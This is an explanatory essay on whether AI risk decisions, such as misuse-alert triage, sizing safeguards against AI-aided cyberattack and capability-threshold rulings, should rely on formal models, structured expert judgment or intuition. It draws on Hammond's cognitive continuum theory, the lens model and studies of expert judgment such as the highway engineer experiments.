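# When AI risk decisions should rest on formal models and when on expert intuition

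## Three ways to judge an AI risk, and the theory that matches them to tasks

AI companies and governments have to judge how dangerous an AI system is, usually before any harm has occurred that would settle the question. They can calculate the risk from stated assumptions, collect expert opinions under fixed rules, or rely on the overall impression of someone with experience. Kenneth Hammond (1917–2015), a psychologist at the University of Colorado, developed cognitive continuum theory, which places ways of thinking on a scale from intuition to analysis. He argued that people judge most accurately when their place on the scale fits the task. Hammond studied clinicians, highway engineers and weather forecasters, and his reports don't cover the risks of AI systems, so applying the theory to those risks is an inference that may fail.

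The most frequent decision considered here is how to handle a misuse alert. A filter flags a conversation in which a user may be seeking help with a crime, and an analyst has perhaps a minute to dismiss the alert, restrict the account or hand the case to a colleague. Less often, a company must decide how extensive its safeguards should be. If it expects criminals to use its system to break into computer networks, it has to judge how much monitoring, filtering and identity-checking the danger justifies. The rarest decision is whether a new system has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a company or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A committee decides this from the system's test results, and its answer can delay a release or halt a training run.

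### The three methods, applied to cyberattack

A formal model is an explicit rule or calculation that turns stated inputs into an estimate, the same way every time. For the decision about safeguards against AI-aided cyberattack, a simple model would multiply the number of criminal groups, the attempts each group makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the average loss from a success. An analyst runs the calculation for attackers with and without the AI system, and the difference is the extra harm. In an invented example, 50 groups make 20 attempts each a year, the system raises the chance of success from 2% to 3%, and a success costs the victim $1 million. Successes rise from 20 to 30 a year, which adds $10 million of harm.

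The method depends on decomposability, the degree to which a question splits into parts that people can judge separately and recombine by a known rule. Anyone can rerun the calculation, dispute an input and see what changes. But someone had to supply the 3%, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal an error in that figure. If the true chance is 5%, the extra harm is $30 million.

In structured judgment, the company gathers expert judgments and combines them by a procedure it fixed in advance. It might give ten security specialists the same test results and ask each of them privately how many extra successful attacks to expect in a year. The specialists then compare reasons and revise their figures, and the company takes the median. The part of the procedure that draws numerical estimates from experts is called elicitation. Some of the specialists may be unable to explain exactly how they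 reached their figures, but the company decided beforehand whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers, so nobody can pick the rule after seeing the results.

In intuition, a person judges a case quickly and as a whole, by steps they cannot fully state. The head of security, who has dealt with intrusions for twenty years, reads the test report and concludes that the current safeguards are too weak. She may well be right, but if a colleague asks why, the reasons she gives may not be the ones that led her to that conclusion.

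In practice, the methods are often combined. Elicitation often supplies the inputs to a formal model, and someone has to use judgment to choose the model's structure. Hammond (1980), in *The Integration of Research in Judgment and Decision Theory*, observed that economists and psychologists also use partly intuitive judgment to choose among competing analytical models when they have no agreed test for deciding between them.

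### The lens model

Comparing the methods requires some account of what makes any judgment accurate. Hammond took his from Egon Brunswik, an Austro-Hungarian psychologist who worked mainly on perception. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe how Hammond extended Brunswik's ideas from perception to judgment. Brunswik started from the idea that people rarely have direct access to what they want to know, so they judge it from pieces of evidence, called cues. The criterion is the true value or outcome against which one can check a judgment. Brunswik's lens model places the cues between the criterion and the judge, like a lens. Every cue is fallible, and cues often correlate with one another.

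For a capability threshold, the criterion might be how much the AI system would actually help an attacker. The committee is the judge, and its cues would include benchmark scores, reports from testers who tried to misuse the system, and trials in which people attempt a task with and without the system.

Hammond first used the model outside perception in 1955, to study clinicians. In one study he reported, his student Todd had ten clinicians judge the intelligence of 78 patients from Rorschach inkblot tests. The median correlation between their judgments and the patients' IQ test scores was 0.47. It rose to 0.64 when the clinicians could also use the record of what the patients had said. Because Todd had measured the cues separately, Hammond could also see that some clinicians relied on cues that had no bearing on IQ, while others ignored cues that did.

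In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues turned the picture into an equation, which Ledyard Tucker simplified the same year:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion over many cases. A researcher finds the other terms by fitting two weighted sums of the cues, one that best predicts the criterion and one that best predicts the judgments.

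- Re is the predictability of the task, meaning the correlation between the criterion and its best weighted sum of cues. At 1 the cues settle the matter, and at 0.5 even an ideal user of the weighted sum would often be wrong.
- Rs is the judge's consistency, or cognitive control. It is the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that best predicts them. A judge who weighs the same evidence differently on Monday and Friday has a low Rs.
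- G is knowledge: the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums. It is high when the judge leans on the cues in roughly the way the criterion depends on them.
- C is the knowledge that weighted sums miss. It is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, and it is positive when the judge has correctly noticed, for example, that two cues matter only in combination.
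- The square roots measure how much each weighted sum leaves over, in the criterion and in the judgments respectively. If either sum leaves nothing over, C has no effect.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that Re is 0.8, Rs is 0.7, G is 0.9 and C is zero. The judge's accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. If a computer applies the judge's own weighted sum without lapses, Rs becomes 1 and accuracy rises to 0.72, although nobody has learned anything new about the task. The computer loses whatever the judge knew beyond the weighted sum, so a judge with a C above 0.5 would still do better in this example. But Dhami and Mumpower cite a finding that in most judgment tasks the part of accuracy that comes from C is negligible. Much of the case for formal models is that they gain accuracy through consistency and usually lose little by ignoring C. That case holds only where the cues are on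 record and somebody knows roughly how to weigh them.

Researchers can also use the equation to explain why one group of judges is more accurate than another. Hammond and his colleagues reanalyzed a study in which clinicians at three levels of experience predicted the IQ scores of 30 patients from ten cues. The task's predictability was 0.79. The more sophisticated clinicians scored higher only on G; the groups did not differ in consistency or in C. Across 249 studies that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed in 2008, accuracy averaged 0.56.

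Low predictability limits how accurate any weighted sum can be, and the psychologist Berndt Brehmer found that it also makes judges less consistent. He explained that when a task is uncertain, judges get noisy feedback on the accuracy of their earlier judgments, and they keep changing their approach without being able to tell whether the change helped.

This equation has two limits that matter for AI. The first is that it measures accuracy as a correlation, which ignores scale. A panel whose forecasts of successful attacks were always ten times the true number would score a perfect 1, but a company sizing its safeguards also needs the level to be right. Where experts state probabilities, the company needs those probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen, and the equation has no term for calibration.

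The second limit is that the full equation requires knowing the criterion for many cases. Another of Hammond's students, Herring, asked clinicians to judge from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anesthesia. No objective measure of the outcome was available, so Hammond could report only how far two clinicians agreed. Dhami and Mumpower list the usual reasons a criterion is missing: nobody can establish the right answer, obtaining it would be unethical or illegal, it will not arrive in time, or the cases are hypothetical or lie in the future. All of these can apply to a ruling on a capability threshold. Researchers sometimes substitute expert opinion, but then they measure only agreement with the experts and cannot tell whether the experts are right. A criterion is easier to obtain for misuse alerts, since a company can follow up a sample of accounts and learn what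 their owners were doing.

### A continuum in place of two systems

The lens model describes how well judges use cues, but not how they think while doing so. Hammond tried to fill that gap with cognitive continuum theory. In *A Theoretically Based Review of Theory and Research*, Hammond (1986) complained that philosophers and scientists had treated intuition and analysis as rivals since antiquity. Analysis is slow, deliberate reasoning by steps that one can state and check. Admirers of intuition credited it with leaps to great discoveries. Most judgment researchers of the 1960s and 1970s thought it inferior, and measured people's intuitive answers against the output of a formal rule such as Bayes' theorem. In *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition*, Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984) pointed out that intuition could at best match the rule in these comparisons, because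 the rule's output was the standard.

Hammond rejected the division into two systems in favor of a continuum from pure intuition to pure analysis. He held that most thinking falls in between and mixes the two. He called this mixture quasirationality, a term he took from Brunswik, and equated it with common sense. Someone thinking this way can partly defend a conclusion and retrace some of the steps behind it. An example is a reviewer who works through a written checklist of dangerous abilities and then weighs the items by feel.

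The poles differ in several marks, which Hammond (1988), in *Judgement and Decision Making in Dynamic Tasks*, set out as follows.

| Mark | Intuition | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive control | low | high |
| Speed | rapid | slow |
| Awareness of the process | low | high |
| Way of combining cues | weighted average | a rule specific to the task |
| Errors | normally distributed | few, but large |
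| Confidence | high in the answer, low in the method | low in the answer, high in the method |

The row on errors goes back to Brunswik, who compared reasoning to a railway junction where every track is well built but only one leads to the right destination. A person who takes the wrong switch travels smoothly to the wrong place. Perception combines many weak cues, so its errors are frequent but usually small. If the same holds for AI risk, a team that triages alerts by intuition will make many small mistakes, while a company that misplaces a decimal point in its formal model may undersize all its safeguards at once. Which pattern is worse depends on how much harm a single large error would do.

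The row on confidence is the least reliable, because Hammond predicted in 1986 that intuitive judges would have low confidence in their judgments, which contradicts both the 1984 and the 1988 reports. How certain an expert seems is therefore poor evidence of how the expert was thinking.

Hammond argued that people also move along the continuum when their current approach fails, and stay where they are while it succeeds. Someone whose hunches keep failing tries to reason the problem out, and someone whose calculations fail starts to guess. Changes in the task also move people. Hammond described an operator who reads instruments one after another, with time to anticipate each reading, and then has to take in new and unexpected data from several at once. The operator shifts toward intuition and can no longer explain his actions afterwards. The shift goes further if news of the outcome is slow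 to arrive. Analysts who handle misuse alerts could go through the same change during a large coordinated attack, but this extrapolates from Hammond's argument, and he offered no data on anything like it.

The three methods can reasonably be lined up with Hammond's continuum, with formal models at the analytical end, structured judgment in the middle, and intuition at the other end. Hammond did not draw this alignment himself. He was describing how one person thinks, whereas a formal model or a panel is an arrangement within an organization. A computer running a formal model does no thinking in his sense. People did the thinking when they built the model, and they may have done it analytically or in a hurry.

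### Which features of a task pull which way

Hammond's most practical contribution was to describe tasks as carefully as others had described minds. He listed eleven task properties that lead people to rely more on intuition or more on analysis.

| Property of the task | Pulls toward intuition | Pulls toward analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cues | more than five | few |
| Measurement of cues | by perception | objective and reliable |
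| Values of the cues | continuous and highly variable | yes-or-no or other discrete values |
| Cue redundancy | high | low |
| Prior decomposition | low | high |
| Certainty of the criterion | low | high |
| Relation of cues to criterion | linear | nonlinear |
| Proper weights of the cues | equal | unequal |
| Organizing principle | unavailable | available |
| Display of cues | all at once | one after another |
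| Time | brief | long |

Hammond explained the mechanism in 1986. People who face many cues at once, with no theory of how they fit together, cannot work through them in order, so they average them. When two or three cues arrive in sequence, people can apply an if-then rule or multiply one cue by another, which hardly anyone can do mentally with six.

Cue redundancy is the degree to which cues are correlated and so repeat one another's information. High redundancy favors intuition, as does a large number of cues. When any cue can stand in for another, a judge can shift attention among them without noticing and still reach nearly the same answer. Suites of AI benchmarks may be redundant in this way, since a system that does well on one coding test will often do well on the next.

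Prior decomposition means that someone has split the problem into parts before the judge sees it. A specialist who is asked separately about the number of attackers, their attempts and their rate of success has to consider each part deliberately, while one who is shown a demonstration of an attack and asked for an overall view does not. Certainty of the criterion matters because people give up careful reasoning when irreducible chance repeatedly defeats it.

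An organizing principle is a known method for turning the cues into an answer, such as a physical law, a statistical theorem or an engineering manual. Having one can override everything else on the list. Hammond noted that a task that presents a novice with more than five cues may present an expert with only two, because the expert groups them. But experts who do not receive information in the form they need may do no better than novices. A network security veteran who has to judge an AI system's ability to deceive its testers could be in that position.

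By the list's criteria, the misuse alert falls near the intuitive pole because it presents many overlapping cues on a single screen and allows about a minute to decide. The cyberattack estimate is closer to the analytical pole because it breaks down well into parts, although some of its inputs are guesses. The threshold ruling has features of both. The committee has weeks to decide and objective test scores, but the scores overlap, the criterion is uncertain and no accepted principle connects scores to harm. Hammond thought policy makers normally face this kind of mixture. They may have the outline of an analytical model, from a laboratory or from pure theory, but tangled circumstances and questions of value prevent them from applying it directly. He concluded that their tasks induce quasirationality.

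These placements are rough, and the theory cannot make them exact because, as Hammond admitted, it gives no weights for the properties and no formula for combining them. When Hammond and colleagues measured tasks, they added the scores on eight properties because they considered addition the safest choice without better information.

The list also omits the stakes. Hammond quoted a warning from McAllister, Mitchell and Beach (1979) that people decide more analytically when a decision is significant, irreversible and their own responsibility. He conceded that none of these conditions appears in his tables. All three may hold for the release of a dangerous AI system, so a committee might analyze a threshold question far more than the question's other features would predict.

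### Surface and depth

A task's depth is the set of relations that connect the cues to the criterion, and its surface is the display that the judge sees. The two can favor different kinds of thinking, because a designer can display the same task in many ways. Hammond and colleagues gave the example of a logic problem, which is analytical in its depth but which a teacher can present in symbols, a programming language, ordinary prose, a diagram or a picture. Each successive format moves the surface further toward intuition without changing the logic. The theorists used the term congruence for cases where surface and depth sit at the same place on the continuum, and they expected it to improve accuracy.

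People can judge less accurately from an analytical display of numbers than from a picture of the same data. Hammond cited a study by Stock and Watson (1984) in which accountants judged bond ratings more accurately from cartoon faces whose features represented financial figures than from the figures themselves. This was true even of the more highly trained accountants.

Whoever prepares the evidence on an AI system thus has some influence over how the committee will think. A table of success rates and a video of the system breaking into a network can come from the same test, but on Hammond's account they would prompt different kinds of thinking. The relation between success in the test and harm in the world is the same in both cases. A company could quickly change the format of its briefings, but that would not make the underlying question more certain or easier to break into parts.

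### Two claims, only one of which supports advice

Hammond made two separate claims. The first is that tasks "induce, but do not compel" a matching way of thinking, so people can still make hasty guesses from numbers or analyze a picture endlessly. The second, which he called the correspondence-accuracy principle, is that people are more accurate when their way of thinking more closely matches the task's place on the continuum.

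The first claim alone doesn't support any advice about method. If a crowded screen and a short deadline push analysts into intuition, a manager can predict how they will think but still doesn't know whether to accept it or to slow them down and give them a scoring rule. That choice depends on which way of thinking gives better answers, which only the second claim addresses. Dhami and Thomson (2012), in *On the relevance of Cognitive Continuum Theory and quasirationality*, rely on the second claim when they recommend the theory to management researchers as a way to recognize when quasirationality may outperform both analysis and intuition.

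Part of the second claim is common sense, since few people would doubt that analysis beats intuition on a task suited to analysis. The other part is that intuition beats analysis on a task suited to intuition, and Hammond acknowledged that this defied both common sense and the research of his day. He argued that analysis can fail in ways intuition does not. On a task with no sound organizing principle, someone who insists on a formula may choose the wrong one, use bad information or make an arithmetic mistake.

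Hammond's 1986 list of conditions that induce intuition includes an unfamiliar task, a lack of training, minimal feedback and the absence of any outcome to check against. Nobody has had the chance to develop good intuitions under those conditions, so it would be odd if intuition were the best guide there. Hammond answered this objection by appealing to the robustness of averaging. A person who combines many relevant cues will come close to the right answer even with the wrong weights, and so has less need to learn the right ones. This argument doesn't apply to judges who rely on irrelevant cues, as some of Todd's clinicians did, and in a field as young as AI risk it is often unclear which cues are relevant.

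Testing the second claim therefore requires having the same people think about the same task in different ways and checking their answers against a criterion. Hammond and colleagues ran such a test with 21 highway engineers and described the link they found between correspondence and accuracy as weak.

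## What tests of cognitive continuum theory found

Hammond and colleagues recruited highway engineers because they were trained both to analyze and to judge by eye. The 21 men, aged 30 to 70, each spent about 20 hours on the study. Every engineer judged the same 40 stretches of two-lane rural road in Colorado under nine conditions, rating three qualities from three kinds of display. The researchers could therefore compare each engineer's intuition with his own analysis instead of with a textbook rule.

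### Three qualities and three displays

Aesthetics was the most intuitive subject, because the engineers had no method for calculating how attractive a road is and no agreed list of cues. The criterion was the opinion of 91 citizens, who had rated or ranked the roads from film strips, slides or photocopied frames. Safety was in the middle, because engineers broadly agree on which cues matter, such as lane width, but had no established formula for combining them. Its criterion was each road's accident rate per vehicle mile, averaged over seven years. Capacity, the number of vehicles a road can carry in an hour under ideal conditions, was the most analytical. Its criterion was the average result of two procedures in the *Highway Capacity Manual*, a standard reference for road design.

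Only the safety judgments were scored against what had happened on the roads. Engineers scored well on aesthetics by agreeing with the public and on capacity by agreeing with the manual. Predicting how much harm an AI system will do is closer to judging road safety, so the safety results deserve the most weight in any inference about AI.

The film strips showed each road in about 100 frames, and the engineers rated it from 1 to 10. The bar graphs instead showed the measured values of eight to ten cues. In the third condition, the engineers received the names of the same cues, paper and a calculator, and each wrote a formula meant to cover every two-lane rural road, without seeing any individual roads. One safety formula used a 32-point scale, with 12.8 points for narrow lanes and shoulders, 12.8 for obstacles, curves and intersections, and 6.4 for the mix of traffic and no-passing zones.

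Each formula was a small formal model that one person built, usually in about an hour. The film strips called for intuition, and the bar graphs for quasirationality. Nobody worked in a panel, so the study did not test structured judgment.

All the engineers went through the displays in the same order, at least a week apart: film strips, then bar graphs, then formulas. The researchers fixed the order because earlier work had shown that analyzing a problem affects later intuitive judgments of it, but that intuitive judgments don't affect later analysis. As a result, the engineers had the most practice by the time they wrote their formulas, so any benefit from practice would have favored analysis.

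### Scoring the tasks and the thinking

To test the theory, the researchers had to place both the tasks and the engineers' thinking on the continuum. Their task continuum index covered eight of the properties on Hammond's list, leaving out the time available, the spread of the cue values and whether the cues appeared together. Higher scores mean a condition should induce more analysis.

| Subject | Film strip | Bar graph | Own formula | Average |
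|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 1.844 | 3.531 | 4.094 | 3.156 |
| Safety | 5.377 | 6.904 | 7.466 | 6.582 |
| Capacity | 6.957 | 8.564 | 9.127 | 8.216 |

The topic being judged affected the score more than the display did. The average score rose by about five points from aesthetics to capacity, but by only about two from film strip to formula. Writing a formula for aesthetics still scored lower than judging safety from a film strip.

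The cognitive continuum index measured how analytically an engineer had thought under each condition. It combined four marks:

- **Consistency.** For the film strips and bar graphs, this was how well a weighted sum of the cues reproduced the engineer's ratings. For the formulas, it was how closely the formula he handed in agreed with the one he had meant to write.
- **Departure from a weighted sum.** Judgments that fitted a more complicated rule counted as more analytical.
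- **The pattern of errors.** Many tiny errors and a few very large ones counted as analytical.
- **Confidence.** An engineer who trusted his method more than his answers counted as more analytical.

For each engineer separately, the researchers put the four marks on a common scale and added them. The scores can therefore show whether an engineer thought more analytically about capacity than about beauty, but not whether he was more analytical than a colleague.

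The index is biased toward linking analysis with accuracy because consistency raises both. An engineer who becomes more consistent will score as more analytical and, with the same knowledge, will also be more accurate, since consistency is one of the factors that make up accuracy in the lens model equation. Some association between analysis and accuracy would therefore appear even if the engineer had learned nothing about roads from analysis.

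### Tasks do shift how people think

Hammond's first claim, that tasks induce a matching way of thinking, held fairly well among the engineers. Hammond and colleagues correlated the two indices across the nine conditions for each man. The correlation was positive for 19 of the 21 men and averaged 0.506, so a task's place on the continuum accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in how the engineers thought. Nine of the correlations were statistically significant, a respectable number given that each was based on only nine points.

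The researchers also checked whether each engineer's scores fell in the predicted order. On aesthetics, eight of the 21 men were least analytical with the film strips, more analytical with the bar graphs and most analytical with their formulas. Three or four would be expected to show that order by chance. Seventeen matched at least two of the three predicted comparisons, compared with ten or eleven expected by chance.

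Per point on the task index, changing the display had more than twice the effect of changing the subject. Part of that difference may come from the measurement, since the researchers calculated consistency one way for the formulas and another way for the other two displays.

These scores don't show how the engineers' thinking changed within a session. In *Moment by Moment Variation in the Cognitive Activity of Experts*, Hamm (1985) studied six of the engineers, who had thought aloud while writing their formulas, and scored each statement for signs of intuition and analysis. As the theory predicts, the average statement was more analytical on capacity than on aesthetics. The engineers also switched between intuition and analysis faster on capacity, where they expected more of their formulas, and they used different ways of thinking for different parts of the job. Even while writing equations,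 they relied on intuition some of the time. The same is probably true of analysts who build formal models of AI risk, though the study included none.

In experiments summarized by Hamm, William Howell and his colleagues varied 14 of the task properties, one at a time, in computer-controlled decision tasks. The predicted effects usually appeared, but some depended on other features of the task. Time pressure, for instance, pushed people toward intuition when they had to combine information or decide when to stop collecting it, but not when they had to allocate emergency resources or make a judgment in two stages. Howell suspected that when a task has several coordinated parts, each part needs to be described. Ruling on a capability threshold is such a task, so a tight deadline may not make a committee more intuitive in every part of it.

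The evidence for the first claim is weaker when researchers change a problem's structure rather than its appearance. In *Cognitive adaptation and its consequences*, Dunwoody and colleagues (2000) had people assess threats by combining several cues, shown either as icons or as numbers. The icons produced more intuitive thinking, as predicted. But when the researchers varied the structure of the task, participants' thinking did not follow the predicted pattern. The researchers attributed this to the task's complexity and to participants settling for good enough answers.

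Schaefer (2003), in *Metacognition and Decision Making*, found the opposite of what the theory predicts. He taught 60 students to judge how threatening an incoming aircraft was from cues on a screen. They had 120 practice trials, with the correct answer after each, and then made 80 judgments without help. Schaefer built four versions of the task, which scored from 1.4 to 6.32 on an index modeled on Hammond's. In the two low-scoring versions the threat rose steadily with the cues, and in the two high-scoring versions it rose and then fell. The high-scoring versions should have induced more analysis. But students in the low-scoring versions trusted their method more relative to their answers, which is Hammond's sign of analytical thinking. Schaefer used only that sign to check how the students were thinking, so his result is modest evidence against the theory.

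Together, these studies suggest that the first claim is fairly dependable for displays but doubtful for deeper structure. A company can reasonably expect the format of a briefing to affect how a committee thinks, but it has much less reason to expect the nature of the question to make the committee think about it in the right way.

### The weak link between matching and accuracy

Hammond and colleagues tested the second claim, that people are more accurate when their thinking matches the task. For each engineer, they measured the gap between his score on the cognitive index and the task's score, then correlated that gap with his accuracy across the nine conditions. Engineers were more accurate when the gap was small, and the result was very unlikely to be chance. The correlations averaged −0.370 after a standard statistical transformation, which corresponds to a plain correlation of about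 −0.35 and accounts for about an eighth of the variation in accuracy.

But this figure pools three subjects that differed in difficulty, and a decision-maker normally cannot choose the subject. A committee that has to judge a cyberattack risk can only choose how to think about it. The relevant comparison is therefore within each subject, where the support for the theory mostly disappears:

| Subject | Most accurate thinking, according to the theory | Result |
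|---|---|---|
| Capacity | the most analytical | 7 engineers in exactly the predicted order, 10 more with one departure |
| Safety | in between | no better than chance |
| Aesthetics | the most intuitive | the opposite of the prediction |

The capacity result supports the commonsense half of the claim, that analysis suits an analytical task. The surprising half, that intuition suits an intuitive task, failed when tested on aesthetics. On safety, the only subject with a measured outcome, matching the way of thinking to the task made no detectable difference.

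The conventional view that accuracy rises with analysis, whatever the task, did at least as well as the theory. The researchers tested this simpler rule by counting how many engineers fitted at least two of its three comparisons. Seventeen did on capacity, 12 on safety and 15 on aesthetics, when about ten would be expected by chance. The safety result was not statistically significant. The cognitive index has a built-in bias that favors this rule, so the results do not clearly support analysis either.

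Hammond and colleagues also tested congruence, the agreement between a task's surface and its depth. They gave each condition 2 points if display and subject matched, 1 if they were one step apart and 0 if they were at opposite ends. They printed a correlation of −0.179 between congruence and accuracy, but wrote that congruence was slightly associated with higher accuracy, which would require a positive correlation. The abstract of the journal version, *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition* (Hammond, Hamm and colleagues, 1987), mentions only correspondence.

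There are two reasons to think the minus sign may be right. First, when the researchers analyzed each subject separately, a congruent display helped on capacity, made no significant difference on safety and was associated with lower accuracy on aesthetics. They concluded that these results "clearly disconfirm" their hypothesis. Second, congruence scores averaged 1.33 for the safety conditions and 1 for the other two subjects. Safety was the hardest of the three to predict from its cues, so low accuracy on safety would pull the correlation down even if congruence had no effect. Whichever sign is correct, the study gives a company no good reason to expect that matching a briefing's format to the question will improve judgments.

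Later accounts have nevertheless stated the second claim more firmly. In the 1984 report, the researchers wrote that accuracy was related "in part" to correspondence, and called the relationship weak. The 1987 abstract omits both qualifications. A year later, Hammond wrote that correspondence "did lead to greater judgmental accuracy" among the engineers, although he added that far more research was needed. *Intuitions about intuition*, a later psychology paper, cites the study as showing that people perform best when their thinking matches the task. Readers who learn about the theory from such summaries will think it has more support than it does.

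### How often intuition beat a formula

Hammond and colleagues also concluded, without relying on either index, that analysis as people actually practice it did not set an upper limit on accuracy. On capacity, 11 of 20 engineers judged more accurately from the film strips or the bar graphs than with their own formula, as did 11 of 21 on safety and 3 of 21 on aesthetics.

These counts can easily mislead, because the formula was compared with two other displays and counted as worse if either of them did better. If all three displays had been equally good, one of the other two would have beaten the formula for two thirds of the engineers, or about 14 of 21. The actual counts for capacity and safety were a little below that, and the count for aesthetics was far below it. The results show that analysis is not always best, but not that intuition is usually better. For an engineer with no other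 information, relying on his formula would have been a good choice.

The engineers would also have done well to check their formulas, because 24 of some 60 contained mistakes in writing down what the engineer intended. One engineer started with a weight of 0.10 for each of his ten safety cues, raised the important ones to 0.12 and meant to lower the others to 0.08. He wrote 0.8 instead, so the cues he thought least important dominated the result. His formula was off by 44 points on average, on a scale he had meant to run from 0 to 32, and its correlation with the accident rates was only 0.071.

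Another engineer meant to subtract a set of factors from a road's maximum capacity but put in an extra minus sign. His answers correlated at −0.574 with the criterion, so the roads he rated highest tended to have the lowest capacity. When the researchers removed the sign and corrected one other minor error, the correlation rose to 0.879. His formula for capacity went from the worst to the best, though his knowledge of roads had not changed.

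How much an error changed the results depended on the kind of formula. The researchers compared the faulty formulas with corrected versions, and the median correlation between the two was 0.997 for aesthetics, 0.715 for safety and 0.668 for capacity. For aesthetics, fifteen of the engineers had simply added up weighted cues, and when such cues overlap, a wrong weight changes the total very little. Only four did this for safety, and only four for capacity. The others used more elaborate formulas, in which a mistake could change the result more.

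Dunwoody and colleagues also found the pattern of errors that Brunswik had described, with analytical thinking producing more very small and very large errors than intuition did. A company that makes a single calculation before releasing an AI system cannot rely on being right on average, and a slip as small as an extra minus sign may make its answer badly wrong.

Formulas also lost for reasons other than slips, however. Hammond and colleagues repeated the comparison using the lens model's measure of knowledge, which removes the effects of slips and inconsistency. The film strips or bar graphs still beat the formula for 12 of 20 engineers on capacity, 12 of 21 on safety and 14 of 21 on aesthetics. These figures are close to the two thirds expected by chance. An engineer's knowledge of roads seems to have been about equally good however he expressed it.

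The researchers gave three of the engineers detailed guidance in writing their formulas. On a series of forms, the engineers defined the scale of the answer, grouped overlapping cues and chose a rule for combining them. This took an average of 2 hours and 40 minutes and made no significant difference to accuracy. With three people, the study could have detected only a very large benefit.

### Why formulas won on beauty

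The result most damaging to the theory came from judging the beauty of roads, the task that scored as the most intuitive. None of the 21 engineers had ever calculated a road's beauty, and one predicted that "my confidence will be zero", yet 18 of them judged it most accurately with a formula. Accuracy on this task was also high, with a mean correlation near 0.91, which is rare in studies of expert judgment.

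Hammond and colleagues explained the result afterwards. The citizens' opinions followed a weighted sum of eight cues, which accounted for about 94% of the variation between roads. The cues also overlapped heavily, with an average correlation of 0.56. Under those conditions, even a badly weighted sum will come close to the right answer. The engineers had no theory of beauty and could think of nothing to do except "add up the factors", so they wrote down the same rule that they and the citizens were already using by eye.

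The formula added perfect consistency. In the lens model equation, the task's predictability was about 0.97. Suppose an engineer's knowledge was 0.94 whether he watched a film or wrote a formula. His formula would apply that knowledge consistently, so its accuracy would be 0.97 × 0.94, or about 0.91. If his ratings from film had a consistency of 0.9, their accuracy would be only about 0.82. The engineers' results fit this account well. Only three did better with film strips or bar graphs than with their formulas, but the number rose to 14 once the researchers removed the effect of inconsistency.

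The formulas may have had another advantage over the film strips. The researchers took the cue values for aesthetics from the ratings of 14 of the 91 citizens whose opinions made up the criterion. An engineer's formula therefore used the perceptions of some of the people whose opinions he was trying to predict, while an engineer watching a film had only his own. The bar graphs used the same ratings, so this cannot explain why formulas also beat bar graphs.

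The explanation is convincing, but it weakens the theory considerably. Overlapping cues and a relation that fits a weighted sum are among the properties that Hammond used to place a task at the intuitive end. They also make even a crude formula likely to work well. A task's position on the continuum may therefore predict that people *will* use intuition without giving them a reason to prefer it to a simple sum. Even capacity, the most analytical subject, differed less from the others than its score suggests, since a weighted sum of nine cues reproduced 95% of the variation in the manual's answers.

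The aesthetics formulas worked because somebody had measured the relevant cues and public taste was stable and simple. A company with overlapping benchmark scores may have measurements of the relevant cues, but it doesn't know whether harm depends on those scores in as stable and simple a way as taste depended on the scenery. The success of the aesthetics formulas therefore doesn't show that formulas beat intuition on AI risk.

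### Tests on other people and tasks

Dunwoody and colleagues' test did not support the second claim either. Their participants judged threats more accurately the more analytically they thought, and correspondence did not predict accuracy. The researchers suggested that their task had favored analysis because it was quantitative. They may well be right, but a theory that ranks tasks by how much analysis they need should have been able to predict that. If their measure of analysis included consistency, as Hammond's did, it would also have favored a link between analysis and accuracy.

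Schaefer tested a related prediction, that students would judge more accurately in the versions of his aircraft task that scored as more analytical. They were much less accurate in those versions. On a scale that stretches correlations so they can exceed 1, their accuracy averaged 0.96 when the threat rose steadily with the cues and 0.23 when it rose and then fell. In a second experiment, the threat either fell steadily or fell and then rose, and judgments were again more accurate in the steady version.

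These experiments are stronger evidence against the task index than against the second claim. Each student worked on only one version, so Schaefer was comparing easy problems with hard ones, and people find a curved relation hard to learn however they think about it. To test the second claim properly, he needed students who approached the same version in different ways. The results do suggest that a high score on the index does not guarantee that careful analysis will succeed, because some of the properties that call for analysis also make a problem difficult.

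The best support for intuition comes from 2012 research by Erik Dane, Kevin Rockmann and Michael Pratt, which compared intuition directly with analysis. Boston College reported their finding that people can rely on intuition when they know a subject in depth and are making one broad evaluation that does not contain a series of smaller decisions. The second condition agrees with Hammond's view that a problem nobody has broken into parts favors intuition.

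The first condition is hard to reconcile with Hammond's view that a lack of training favors intuition. A novice and a veteran may both form an overall impression of an AI system's test report, and under a theory based on the task, the two impressions would count much the same. Dane, Rockmann and Pratt's finding gives a reason to trust only the veteran's impression, and only if the veteran has experience with the report's subject.

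## Whether the experts get feedback, and when their intuition can be trusted

Given Dane, Rockmann and Pratt's finding, a company has to work out whether an expert's years of work have taught her anything about the question at hand. The first thing to check when choosing a method is therefore her record with judgments of the same kind. Her intuition may deserve considerable weight if she has made many of them, learned soon afterward what happened, and someone recorded the outcome whichever way the decision went. Seniority and confidence are not substitutes for such a record.

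### When experience turns into skill

Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition served them well, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong. The two psychologists worked for several years to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for observable cues to predict outcomes reliably, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

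They adopted the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is nothing more than recognition, in which a cue brings back a memory that supplies the answer. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who asked them about particular cases found cues that were missing from the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. So an expert who can't explain a judgment may still be right, provided her work has taught her to recognize the relevant cues.

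A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players don't know the next card, but they can learn to play well because good play wins more often over many hands. Kahneman and Klein thought that people who make long-term political forecasts have almost nothing stable to learn, and that practice doesn't help them.

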